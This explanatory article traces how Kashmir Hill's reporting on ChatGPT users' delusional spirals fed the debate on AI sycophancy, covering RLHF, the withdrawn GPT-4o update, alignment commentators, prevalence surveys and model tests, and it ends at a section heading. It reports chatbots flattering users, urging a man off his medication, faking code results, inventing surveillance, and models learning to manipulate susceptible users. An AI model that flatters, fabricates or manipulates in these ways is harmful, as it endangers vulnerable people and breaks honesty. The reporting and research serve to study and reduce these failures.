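# How Kashmir Hill's chatbot reporting shaped the debate on AI sycophancy

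## ChatGPT's flattery problem and Hill's first story on delusions, April to June 2025

Kashmir Hill covers technology as a features writer at the New York Times and wrote *Your Face Belongs to Us*, a book about a start-up and the end of privacy. In 2025 she reported on people who fell in love with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, or who came to believe false and sometimes dangerous things in long conversations with it.

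Hill's first story about chatbot users' delusions came out on June 13, 2025, about six weeks after OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT because it flattered users too much. Researchers call this fault sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and praise its user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. They had already studied it for several years, mostly with test questions and rating data.

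### How human ratings can teach a model to flatter

Sycophancy can come from the way companies turn a text predictor into an assistant. The model first learns to predict text from a huge body of writing. Its developers then train it on examples of good answers, followed by reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that during reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

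In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. If people even slightly favour answers that share their opinions or praise their work, the reward model learns that preference along with their preference for accuracy and clear writing. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

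Training can turn raters' slight preference for flattery into a much stronger one in the model. In the textbook version of RLHF, the gap between two answers' reward scores equals the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one to the other. Training multiplies the model's odds of giving the preferred answer by e^(gap/β), where β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. Suppose raters pick a flattering answer over an equally accurate plain one 55 times in 100. The gap is ln(55/45), or about 0.2. If β is 0.1, the odds of the flattering answer rise by a factor of e², or about seven, and a model that flattered in half of such cases before training now does so in about 88%. These numbers are illustrative, and real training mixes in many other signals.

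Researchers worried about sycophancy before ChatGPT existed. In September 2021, Ajeya Cotra's *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* compared the trainer of a powerful model to an eight-year-old who inherits a $1 trillion company and has to hire an adult to run it. The child cannot judge the candidates' plans and may well hire a "Sycophant", who does whatever pleases the child in the short term. Cotra's "sycophant models" would "single-mindedly pursue human approval", and her examples were much graver than flattery, such as a financial adviser model that puts its customers into Ponzi schemes because the returns look excellent. She also doubted that penalising such behaviour would cure it, since the model might learn to hide it instead.

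In 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, used language models to write large sets of test questions and observed that sycophancy tended to increase with model size. A year later, Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in several commercial assistants. They also examined the preference data, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) recounts that responses matching a user's views were more likely to be preferred. Anthropic's 2023 work also used a set of 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that only volcanic activity forms mountains. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites the work's finding that models trained to predict human preferences often favoured a convincing sycophantic reply over a more accurate one.

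It is less clear how much of the flattery RLHF itself causes. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) calls the earlier evidence "mostly observational". Some kinds of sycophancy get stronger after RLHF, and agreeable answers win comparisons, but these facts alone do not separate the effect of the ratings from other causes.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that gave anyone an example of sycophancy to try. It finished the rollout the next day. Chief executive Sam Altman announced on X that the company had improved the model's "intelligence and personality".

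Users complained almost at once. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a user who jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT answered that it "has potential". Georgetown Law collected the case of a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user for "speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully". Another user wrote that after an hour of conversation, the model was insisting that the user was a divine messenger.

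Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday, the company began fully restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI published two explanations of the withdrawn update. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, posted on April 29, described the update as "overly flattering or agreeable" and attributed this to too much weight on short-term feedback. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) found this post "relatively thin", though he thought it notable that OpenAI had published anything at all. He much preferred the second explanation, of May 2, and likened it to a good postmortem of a service outage.

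According to that second post, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the user ratings probably increased sycophancy further. This is the rating problem described above, except that the ratings came from the product's own users during their own conversations. OpenAI called its diagnosis an "early assessment". Georgetown Law noted at the end of July that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for outsiders to verify them.

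In the post, OpenAI acknowledged that it had launched the update even though some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Small-scale A/B tests, which compare results between users who get the new version and those who don't, had looked good. OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation for sycophancy, three years after Anthropic had built one. It promised to add such tests and to let personality problems block a launch. It also conceded that the update had gone beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions", and that this raised concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. OpenAI had therefore publicly connected sycophancy with users' mental health before Hill's story appeared.

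### Earlier reports of delusions

Others had also linked chatbots to delusions. In 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that chatbots might trigger delusions in people prone to psychosis. In April 2025, a 27-year-old teacher started a Reddit thread titled "Chatgpt induced psychosis". Her partner was convinced that ChatGPT gave him "the answers to the universe", and she found in his chat logs that it talked to him as if he were the next messiah. People replied with similar stories about their relatives and partners.

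Miles Klee reported on the thread for Rolling Stone on May 4, in an article that Mind Matters quotes at some length. The teacher told Klee that her partner of seven years first used ChatGPT to organise his day and was captivated by it within four or five weeks. FlowingData's *When AI chatbots affect real relationships* (2025) reproduces a passage in which she recalled him crying as he read out messages that called him a "spiral starchild" and a "river walker". Victor Tangermann's *ChatGPT Users Are Developing Bizarre Delusions*, a report on Klee's article for the technology site Futurism, adopted the phrase "ChatGPT-induced psychosis". Futurism published a further investigation of users' delusions on June 10, three days before Hill's story.

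### The story of June 13

Hill's article, "They Asked an A.I. Chatbot Questions. The Answers Sent Them Spiraling", began with messages she received. She told the podcast The Jordan Harbinger Show that after writing about a woman in love with ChatGPT, she started hearing from people in something like manic episodes who believed they had uncovered a groundbreaking theory or could talk to spirits. ChatGPT had sent some of them to her. The Decoder's *NYT reporter says ChatGPT is steering users who are losing touch* reports that the chatbot repeatedly suggested her as a contact and described her as "empathetic" and "grounded", a person who "might actually hold space for the truth behind this". Because these people contacted Hill themselves, their cases can show that such conversations happen but not how often.

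The main case was Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan. He had used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice since 2024, and in May 2025 he asked it about simulation theory, the idea that we live in a computer-generated world. "This world wasn't built for you," it told him. "It was built to contain you." Torres spent the following week believing that he had to unplug his mind from a false reality. When he told the chatbot which drugs he was taking, it told him to stop his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication and to take more ketamine, an anaesthetic. He did so, and he also cut off friends and family on its advice. When he asked about jumping from a 19-storey building, it told him that he could fly if he fully believed it.

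Hill wrote, based on what Torres and his mother told her, that Torres had no history of mental illness that might cause breaks with reality. The blogger John Gruber (2025) questioned that description the same day because of Torres's prescriptions. Torres also recalled a message urging him to get mental help. The message vanished almost at once, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT touts conspiracies, pretends to communicate with metaphysical entities*. ChatGPT explained it away as outside interference.

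Torres eventually confronted the chatbot, writing, "Stop gassing me up and tell me the truth." It answered, "You were supposed to break." Raw Story's *'You were supposed to break'* reports that ChatGPT then claimed to have broken 12 other people and told Torres that only he could make sure it happened to nobody else. Jared Moore, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Hill, "It's just still being sycophantic." His explanation is more convincing than taking the reply as a confession, because Torres now suspected a plot and the chatbot supplied one with him as its hero. The chatbot's claim is not evidence that it had broken anyone else.

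Two other cases ended in violence. Allyson, a 29-year-old mother of two who felt lonely in her marriage, turned to ChatGPT in March and came to regard an entity called Kael as her true partner. When her husband confronted her she attacked him; she faced domestic abuse charges, and the couple were divorcing when Hill wrote. Alexander Taylor, 35, had diagnoses of bipolar disorder and schizophrenia. He fell in love with a persona called Juliet, became convinced that OpenAI had killed her and talked of revenge on the company's executives. He punched his father, who called the police. Taylor then took up a knife and threatened "suicide by cop", and officers shot him dead. (Tom's Hardware wrongly reported that he took his own life.)

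The faulty April update, which was in general use for only a few days, cannot fully explain either case, because Allyson's conversations began before it and Torres's crisis came after OpenAI had removed it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries later pointed out that OpenAI had gone back to a version from late March, one of those Altman had called "too sycophant-y and annoying".

Hill also reported a test by Vie McCoy of Morpheus Systems, an AI research firm, who gave dozens of models prompts that suggested delusional or mystical thinking. GPT-4o affirmed the beliefs in 68% of the test cases, according to eWeek's *Inside the AI Conversations Pushing People to the Brink*. McCoy called this "a solvable issue" and said that a model which notices a break from reality should encourage the user to talk to a friend. Her figure does not measure how often real conversations go wrong, and test prompts of this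 kind cannot reproduce a week of conversation like Torres's. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) came closer by giving five models the same escalating delusional conversation at three lengths. GPT-4o was in the high-risk group, along with Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro.

OpenAI gave no interview, but a spokeswoman acknowledged in an emailed statement, which Georgetown Law reproduces, that ChatGPT can feel more personal than earlier technologies, "especially for vulnerable individuals". She said the company was working to reduce the ways it "might unintentionally reinforce or amplify existing, negative behavior". The word "existing" fits Taylor, who had a long-standing illness, better than it fits Torres as Hill described him.

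Hill's own term, in both the article and the later podcast interview, was "delusional spiral". Tom's Hardware also quotes the words "possible psychosis" from her story. But there is no good reason to credit her with coining "AI psychosis", which is an informal label, not a diagnosis. In the interview, the phrase came from the show, and the Reddit thread had used a close variant weeks before she published.

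### Grading the evidence for influence

Many people wrote about chatbots and delusions within a few weeks of each other, so later work on the subject may or may not owe something to Hill. The strongest evidence of her influence is a statement by the people who did the work that her reporting prompted it or supplied its material. Georgetown Law's brief of July 30, 2025 is a clear case. Four former US government technologists wrote it and state that Hill's article prompted it, though they took much of their account of the April update from OpenAI's own posts.

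A citation alone is weaker evidence of influence. *AI Induced Psychosis*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical work on AI safety, mentions Torres in its background section, but its author says the project grew out of earlier adversarial testing of an open OpenAI model. The author knew of the case but may well have run the same tests without it.

Work on the same problem with no stated link to Hill counts as parallel. This includes Klee's article and OpenAI's promises of May 2, which Hill's June story cannot have caused because they came first. The grade is less certain for anything later, since some of that work may have drawn on her reporting without saying so.

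## How alignment writers and sceptics used the story, June to September 2025

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, responded to Hill's story on the day it came out. He focused on Alexander Taylor, whom police shot after he fell in love with a ChatGPT persona. Yudkowsky thought the case refuted "alignment by default", the hope that ordinary training on human writing and human ratings will produce an AI that treats people well. He argued that ChatGPT handles language well enough to recognise when a conversation is deepening somebody's insanity, but that it continued anyway.

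Yudkowsky wrote that ChatGPT had talked Taylor into insanity, which is more than Hill reported. Taylor was already ill, although he had used ChatGPT for years without problems before March 2025. Yudkowsky's argument still holds, because a model that worsens an existing illness is not treating people well either.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long weekly newsletter on AI, mentioned Hill by name, went through her three main cases and reprinted much of Yudkowsky's thread. He conceded that people lose touch with reality all the time, and that a few anecdotes and one death prove little without base rates. His own evidence on base rates was thin. Raymond Arnold, a moderator of the forum LessWrong, had estimated that 7 to 20 new users a day were cranks who seemed to be working with a chatbot. Arnold thought the number of cranks before ChatGPT had been about 2 to 5 a day, but he was going from memory,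 and he did not know whether chatbots were creating cranks or just sending them to the forum.

One reader of Yudkowsky's thread drew the opposite conclusion, that alignment by default had worked because ChatGPT had given its users exactly what they wanted. Mowshowitz called it "Misalignment By Default" instead. He wrote that a model learns whatever best serves its training objective, so if that objective is largely users' approval, the model will feed a delusion whenever doing so earns a thumbs-up. He also pointed to a November 2024 study that Hill had cited, in which researchers trained models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate users, and when only some were susceptible, they learned to target those users. The study supports his claim better than any of Hill's cases, because the researchers could observe the training produce the behaviour.

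Yudkowsky credited the New York Times, and Mowshowitz credited Hill by name. Her reporting gave both men cases to support views they already held. Yudkowsky had speculated in October 2024 that chatbots might drive some people into clinical psychosis. Mowshowitz's *AI Craziness Notes*, written after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, no longer draws on Hill's reporting, so it counts as work parallel to hers. It relies on simulated-user tests and on forum posts, including one in which Adele Lopez argues that most of these episodes are not psychosis. Lopez described chatbot personas that persuade users to spread them, and she found far fewer cases before GPT-4o's update of March 27.

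### Pressman's moral panic and structural fault

John David Pressman, who writes about the psychology of language models as jdp, took up the subject in July 2025 after Geoff Lewis, a well-known venture capitalist, posted strange ChatGPT screenshots. Pressman recognised them as imitations of an online horror-fiction wiki. In *On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy* (2025), he wrote that the affair had "all the hallmarks of a moral panic". He argued that because ChatGPT had about 122 million daily users, some people were bound to have their first psychotic break within weeks of starting to use it. He added that journalists love stories about corrupting technology, and that both campaigners for an AI pause and talk therapists had reasons to want a panic.

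This line of scepticism predates Hill's article. Andy Masley made a similar argument from numbers two days earlier, in *Stories of AI turning users delusional don't make sense*, dated June 11, 2025.

Pressman nevertheless thought that the flattery was real and came from a structural fault in RLHF. Besides the familiar problem that people like praise, he pointed out that raters can judge only what they can see immediately. If ChatGPT gives advice that pleases a user today but drives away his friends months later, nothing in the training penalises it. Pressman suggested asking users again after days, weeks or months what they thought of a conversation.

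Pressman thought ChatGPT turned up in so many of the cases because OpenAI had given it a memory that carries details from one conversation to the next, so a user could no longer escape a shared delusion by opening a new chat. He proposed switching memory off in a random share of conversations to give the user an occasional fresh view. The idea is plausible and easy to test, but he offered no data for it.

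Some commenters doubted his claim that a different training method would solve the problem. One pointed out that OpenAI already trained some models to follow written principles and that the problem had continued. Others replied that OpenAI used this method on its reasoning models but, as far as they knew, not on GPT-4o, where the problem was worst.

Pressman's post includes a detailed timeline from 2023 to July 2025. It lists the articles by Rolling Stone and Futurism but omits Hill's story. Her reporting appears only indirectly, in the June 13 entry, which is Yudkowsky's remark about alignment by default, made in response to her. Nothing in the post suggests that her reporting prompted Pressman to write it.

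### What Yudkowsky and Soares made of such cases

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in August 2025 with Nate Soares in *AI-Induced Psychosis*, a page in an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The page is separate from the Alignment Forum post that mentions Torres, which has almost the same title.

The cases matter to Yudkowsky and Soares because models encourage psychosis "while seeming to know better", and because they keep doing so even though their developers try hard to stop them. Yudkowsky and Soares do not argue that small harms today foreshadow bigger ones, and they grant that chatbots also do a lot of good.

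They explain the first reason by imagining a man called John, who agrees that it is bad to inflame psychosis and that telling a fragile person he is a genius with cosmic secrets would inflame it. John then tells his fragile friends just that. They argue that nobody should give John a great deal of power, whether or not his friends were going to break down anyway. ChatGPT likewise gives sound answers about psychosis in the abstract but behaves differently in the conversation itself. They conclude that knowing what is good does not make a model act on it.

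For the second reason, Yudkowsky and Soares review OpenAI's attempts to fix the problem. In late April the company replaced an instruction to match the user's "vibe" with one against "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". GPT-5 then cut sycophantic replies in OpenAI's own tests from 14.5% to under 6%, but ChatGPT was still flattering people on August 19. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that training gives a model "brittle proxies" of the goals its developers wanted, and that this gap would be disastrous in a far more capable system.

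Their inference has two weak points. First, they expect companies to get this particular problem mostly under control, but say that this would only hide the underlying strangeness. Persistent flattery would therefore support their view, while an end to it would not count against them, so the cases are weaker evidence than they first appear. Second, they hold that "you don't get what you train for", but in April OpenAI had added a reward for thumbs-up ratings and got a model that sought approval. Mowshowitz's reading, that the model learned what its training rewarded, fits that episode better. The two readings call for different remedies, because better feedback could fix a badly chosen reward but would not help much if a model's drives differ from whatever its developers reward.

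The supplement draws on two of Hill's stories, crediting the New York Times without naming her. One item in its list of incidents describes a man whom ChatGPT told to stop his medication and another who died in a "suicide-by-cop". These details match Torres and Taylor in the June article, though the item leaves out Taylor's diagnoses. The supplement's most striking example comes from her August story about Allan Brooks, which it calls a "deep dive". Her reporting clearly gave the authors material, but there is no clear sign that it prompted them to write, since their chronology starts with the Reddit thread and moves on through Rolling Stone and Futurism.

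### Did ChatGPT cause the delusions or feed them?

John's case shows that the alignment argument does not require ChatGPT to have made a healthy person ill. Hill came closer to making that claim in her opening sentence, which referred to the time before ChatGPT "distorted Eugene Torres's sense of reality and almost killed him". Gruber objected on June 13 that this did not "stand up one iota". He wrote that Hill had plenty of evidence that ChatGPT fed Torres's delusions, but none that it caused them. He pointed to the prescriptions and noted that Torres was the one who brought up the simulation. He did not defend ChatGPT's answers, but he thought the article had "Reefer Madness vibes", a reference to the 1930s film about the horrors of cannabis.

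Gruber was right that one man's story cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot. But Hill attributed the claim to Torres with the words "he said". Asking about simulation theory is also not a delusion, and many people find the idea entertaining and come to no harm. Feeding a delusion is harder to separate from causing one than Gruber allowed. The changes ChatGPT urged Torres to make to his drugs could themselves have disturbed his thinking. If a chatbot gives such advice to an already fragile man, it may well be one of the causes of what follows.

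Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, tried to find out how often people with no history of mental health problems become psychotic in this way. *In Search Of AI Psychosis* (2025), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, reports his survey of 4,156 readers, who agreed to take it before they knew the subject. He asked whether they, their family, their co-workers or any of their 100 closest friends had shown signs of AI psychosis. About 1.7% said yes.

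To estimate a rate, Alexander assumed that each respondent had 50 relatives and co-workers in addition to the 100 friends, or 150 people in all. That gave 623,400 people for the 4,156 respondents, who reported 77 cases among them, or about 1 in 8,000. Since chatbots had been popular for "a year or so", he treated this as a yearly rate and rounded it to 1 in 10,000. He tested the method by asking respondents how many people close to them were identical twins or were called Michael. Their answers implied rates of 0.3% and 1.2%, compared with true rates of about 0.4% and 1.3%.

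Readers described 66 cases clearly enough for Alexander to classify. He set aside six that did not seem psychotic, such as those of people who treated a chatbot as a romantic partner, and sorted the other 60.

| What the reader reported | Cases | Share of the 60 |
|---|---|---|
| A psychotic illness before the AI use | 19 | 32% |
| No earlier psychosis, but a major risk factor | 19 | 32% |
| No known risk factor; odd beliefs, otherwise mostly normal | 16 | 27% |
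| No known risk factor; full psychosis | 6 | 10% |

Taylor would belong in the first row. Torres would probably belong in the second, because Alexander counted drugs that can induce psychosis as a risk factor, and ketamine is one. On these figures, Gruber was right about the typical case. The last row matches the story he accused Hill of telling, and Alexander estimated its frequency at about 1 in 100,000 people a year.

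That last number is based on six people. With sampling error alone, the true share could be anywhere from about 5% to 20%. The classification is also uncertain, because Alexander recorded a risk factor only if the reader happened to mention one, and friends do not always know about a diagnosis or a drug habit. The check with twins and Michaels is ingenious, but it is much easier to know a friend's name than his state of mind. Alexander listed hidden cases, unrepresentative readers, differences between countries and overlapping circles of friends as possible sources of error, and he asked people to treat the result as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

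The survey also has no comparison group, which matters more for the dispute with Gruber. Yudkowsky and Soares put the share of people who ever have a psychotic episode at around 3%. Spread evenly over 60 years, that is a first episode for about 1 person in 2,000 each year, or some 61,000 among Pressman's 122 million daily users, even if chatbots had no effect. This calculation is rough, but the background rate is five times Alexander's broad estimate of 1 in 10,000, so he could have found his 77 cases whether chatbots had caused none of them or most of them.

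Later figures do not establish how common AI psychosis is. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (2026) found 28 patients with AI psychosis among 215,712, or about 1 in 7,700. This is close to Alexander's 1 in 8,000 only by coincidence, because the study covered people already receiving mental health care and counted only cases where doctors had recorded the chatbot use. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of weekly users had conversations with possible warning signs, which is a different measure.

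Alexander's post is only weakly connected to Hill's reporting. Its first sentence links to the New York Times, but it names neither her nor any of the people she wrote about. His proposed mechanism is more useful than his numbers for understanding causation. He suggested that some people have a trait that makes one delusion lead to more, because the belief excites them, the excitement keeps them awake, and the lack of sleep confuses their thinking further. A chatbot that agrees with the first odd idea could start this loop in someone who would otherwise have stayed merely eccentric.

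### A patient whose doctors had the chat logs

Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, described a patient who fits that account well. Ms. A, a 26-year-old medical professional, had never been psychotic or manic. After 36 hours without sleep she began using GPT-4o, and during another sleepless night she tried to find a digital version of her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier. ChatGPT warned her that it could not replace him, but it also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and then said, "You're not crazy." Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, convinced that she could communicate with him.

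She had depression, an anxiety disorder and ADHD, took a prescription stimulant, was badly short of sleep and described herself as prone to "magical thinking". Psychiatrists would correctly call her case new-onset psychosis, and Gruber could fairly call her a person at risk. She understood how language models work, but this evidently did not protect her.

The patient's delusions came back three months after her discharge. She had stopped the antipsychotic drug, restarted the stimulant and lost sleep while travelling. By then she was using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and the second episode developed largely without its encouragement. Pierre and colleagues accept that this points towards her chatbot use being coincidental, and that some of the media coverage may be a moral panic. But they conclude from the logs of the first episode that ChatGPT played "a facilitating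 or mediating role" in forming the delusions, unlike a television that a patient merely believes is sending messages. They had her clinical history as well as the transcripts, so their judgement deserves more weight than a diagnosis made from a newspaper article, whether that diagnosis blames the chatbot or clears it.

They only cite Hill's June and August stories, alongside articles from other outlets. Two of those articles came from the Wall Street Journal, which was reporting on the same problem at the same time. It published a story on July 20 about a man whose dangerous delusions ChatGPT had made worse, according to its own replies, and another on "delusional spirals" on August 7, the day before Hill's story about Brooks. The Journal also reported, according to the podcast Depresh Mode (2025), that a Connecticut man had killed his mother and himself after repeated assurances from ChatGPT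 that he was sane. He too had a troubled history, which included harmful drinking and an earlier suicide attempt (Augustin 2025, *KI-assoziierte Psychose*).

Stevie Chancellor, a computer scientist, told Scientific American that AI can "spark the downward spiral" but does not create the biological conditions that make a person prone to delusions (*Truth, Romance and the Divine*, 2025). The clinical reports so far fit her view. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (2026), Shah and Morrin describe a man whose mania came from drugs and whose chatbot appeared to back up his delusions and contradict medical advice.

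### Could a perfectly rational user spiral?

Gruber's objection suggests that something must already be wrong with a person whom a chatbot can mislead so badly. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested a version of this idea with a mathematical model in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026). A Bayesian revises beliefs strictly by the rules of probability, multiplying the odds of an idea by how many times more likely the new evidence is if the idea is true than if it is false.

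A made-up example shows the danger. A user gives an idea odds of 1 to 99, a 1% chance. The chatbot would agree with her whether or not the idea were true, so its agreement is not evidence and shouldn't change her odds. If she wrongly doubles them after each agreeable reply, they reach 128 to 99 after seven replies, and she now thinks the idea is more likely true than false. After 14 replies, she is more than 99% sure.

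In the model of Chandra and colleagues, the user is unsure about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe, and starts at 50%. Each round has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her current belief.
2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence, each of which has a 3 in 5 chance of pointing to the truth.
3. With probability π the chatbot picks whatever claim, true or invented, will most strengthen the opinion she has just voiced. Otherwise it truthfully reports one of the two pieces at random.
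4. The user updates her belief, and the next round begins.

If a user believes the chatbot is impartial, each reply raises or lowers her odds on the falsehood by a factor of 3/2. Her confidence in it passes 99% once she has heard 12 more replies for it than against it. Chandra and colleagues called this a catastrophic spiral if it happened within 100 rounds, and they simulated 10,000 conversations at each level of π.

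Such spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot and significantly more common even at π = 0.1. At π = 1, half of the users ended up sure of the falsehood, and the other half became just as sure of the truth with no better evidence. A chatbot that made things up at random also misled some users, but fewer, because what it made up did not depend on their opinions.

Forbidding the chatbot to say anything false helped but didn't solve the problem, because it could still choose which true facts to present. With these settings, an impartial chatbot offers evidence for the falsehood 40% of the time, while a sycophantic one choosing between two true facts can find at least one that supports the falsehood 64% of the time.

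Warning the user also helped. Hill had quoted a psychologist, Todd Essig, who wanted chatbots to give regular interactive warnings, and Mowshowitz had doubted that these would do much. In the model, a user who knew that the chatbot might flatter her, and estimated how much it did, spiralled far less often. She was still at significantly higher risk when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. Above 0.5, the flattery became so obvious that she learned to discount it. Selecting truths worked better on this wary user than inventing falsehoods, probably because selection is harder to detect.

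These results depend on a simple model in which the user hears only from the chatbot, never loses sleep and starts out undecided. Few people start out thinking it 50% likely that they live in a simulation. Chandra and colleagues note that a stronger initial belief in the truth lowers all the rates but doesn't change the pattern. They also model only belief, and psychosis involves much more than that.

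The paper opens with Torres, cites four of Hill's stories and uses Torres and Brooks to justify modelling a wary user, because both came to suspect the chatbot of flattery and kept spiralling. Its mathematics comes from older work on polarisation and persuasion. As a reply to Gruber, the model shows that a false belief can spiral without prior illness or faulty reasoning, though it cannot show that this happened to Torres.

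## The Allan Brooks transcript and the tests that followed, August 2025 to 2026

Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter from outside Toronto, spent 300 hours over 21 days in May 2025, an average of more than 14 hours a day, talking to ChatGPT about a supposed mathematical discovery that was false. He asked more than 50 times whether what it was telling him was real, and each time it assured him that it was. Brooks was one of the two men Chandra and colleagues had in mind when they modelled a wary user.

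Hill and her Times colleague Dylan Freedman published Brooks's story on August 8, 2025, and DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens* reprints it in full. They found Brooks through a comment he had posted on Reddit, and he gave them his entire ChatGPT history. He had written 90,000 words and ChatGPT more than a million. Hill and Freedman read hundreds of the roughly 3,000 pages, used AI systems to search and summarise the conversations, and sent parts to outside experts. An expert can use a transcript, but not a user's memories, to check which side introduced each idea.

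### From pi to a levitation machine

On May 6, Brooks's eight-year-old son showed him a video about memorising 300 digits of pi, and Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain the number. When the conversation drifted to physics, Brooks said that current ways of modelling the world seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful".

Helen Toner, a director at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former OpenAI board member, reviewed the transcript and saw this as the point where ChatGPT's answers, until then fairly plain and accurate, became full of flattery. She attributed the change partly to training on human ratings. OpenAI had withdrawn the faulty April update about a week earlier, so that update was not the cause.

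Brooks, who had not finished high school, was sceptical. At midnight, eight hours after his first question, he asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT told him he was "not even remotely crazy" and listed people without formal degrees who had changed the world, including Leonardo da Vinci.

Toner's second explanation for answers like this was that chatbots are "improv machines". They choose their next words partly from the conversation so far, as an improvising actor builds on a scene. Once the scene was about earth-shattering mathematics, telling Brooks to get some sleep and talk to a friend would have spoiled it. She thought this tendency got worse as a conversation grew longer.

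She also suspected the cross-chat memory feature that OpenAI had introduced in February and that Pressman had blamed in July. Hill and Freedman noted that reports of delusional chats seemed to increase around the time the feature arrived. That timing is weak evidence, since OpenAI also changed GPT-4o itself in late March.

Five days into the conversation, Brooks named the chatbot Lawrence, after the British butler his friends joked he would have when he got rich. Lawrence called the new theory Chronoarithmics and recommended it for uses ranging from logistics to quantum physics. When Brooks wanted proof, it ran simulations and reported that it had cracked industry-standard encryption. It had written real programs at first, but faked the result when they failed to produce one. The mathematician Terence Tao, who was not persuaded by the formulas or the programs, told the Times that a language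 model asked for code to verify something will often "just cheat".

The fake result convinced Brooks that he could break encryption and had to warn the world. He contacted the US National Security Agency and other bodies with messages Lawrence had drafted. Only one person replied, a mathematician at a US federal agency who asked for proof. Lawrence explained away the silence, telling Brooks that people weren't responding because his findings were so serious. It later said that at least one security agency was probably watching him.

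By then Brooks was skipping meals, sleeping little and planning a levitation machine. He finally told the whole story to Google's Gemini, which he used at work, and Gemini put the chances of it being true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". He then confronted Lawrence, which wrote after a long exchange that none of it was real. Hill and Freedman attribute the difference to Gemini receiving the entire story in one message, while ChatGPT had built it up piece by piece.

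### Was Brooks ill?

Brooks had no history of mental illness, but experts disagreed about his mental state in May. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist at Stanford, read hundreds of pages of the transcript and saw "signs of a manic episode with psychotic features". She pointed to his long hours without enough food or sleep, his grandiose ideas and his use of cannabis, which can cause psychosis. Brooks replied that he had smoked it for decades without psychological trouble. A therapist he started seeing in July told the Times that he did not think Brooks was psychotic or clinically delusional.

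These opinions may not conflict. Vasan was judging a transcript from May, and the therapist met Brooks at least a month after the delusion had ended, when a manic episode could have passed. Some of the signs Vasan saw, such as lost sleep, could also have been effects of the long conversation with the chatbot.

Several of Brooks's friends also came to believe the story. Louis, his best friend of 20 years, compared it to a television series with a new development every day. Nobody suggested that the friends were manic, so the story could evidently persuade people who were well. But they heard it from a man they trusted, and their belief doesn't settle whether he was well. Brooks is a stronger case than Torres in the dispute over causation, though Scott Alexander would probably have counted Brooks's cannabis use as a risk factor.

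### Claude and Gemini continue the conversation

Most reports of delusions involved ChatGPT, but it also had 700 million weekly users, compared with tens of millions for its competitors. Hill and Freedman tested whether other chatbots would respond similarly by giving excerpts of the conversation to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each excerpt had fewer than 20 messages and ended with one from Brooks, which the model then answered. Both models answered much as ChatGPT had, wherever the excerpt began. When Brooks wrote that he was obsessed and hadn't eaten that day, both confirmed his breakthroughs and encouraged him to eat.

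This small test can show that the problem was not unique to ChatGPT, but not how often Claude or Gemini would reinforce a delusion, because every excerpt came from one man's conversation. Both models were also continuing a conversation that ChatGPT had already shaped. They might continue a delusion that they would never have started, and Gemini's blunt answer to Brooks suggests that the starting point matters a great deal.

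Hill and Freedman reached the models through developer interfaces, which let them insert earlier messages. The audit *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out that testers almost never use the apps and websites that people normally use.

A later and larger test supports their result for both models. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent fifteen models the same 30 messages, one a day, from a fictional user whose odd experiences develop into psychosis. Each conversation included only that model's own earlier replies, so ChatGPT's replies could not have influenced it. Four psychology students rated the answers. Claude Opus 4 did not treat the messages as a mental health problem until day 24, and Gemini 2.5 Flash never did.

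Newer Claude models did much better. All three from the 4.5 generation identified the problem within a week and told the user to step back from the chatbot. GPT-5.1 Instant identified it on day 7 but never gave that advice, presenting itself as the user's helper.

### Steven Adler reads the million words

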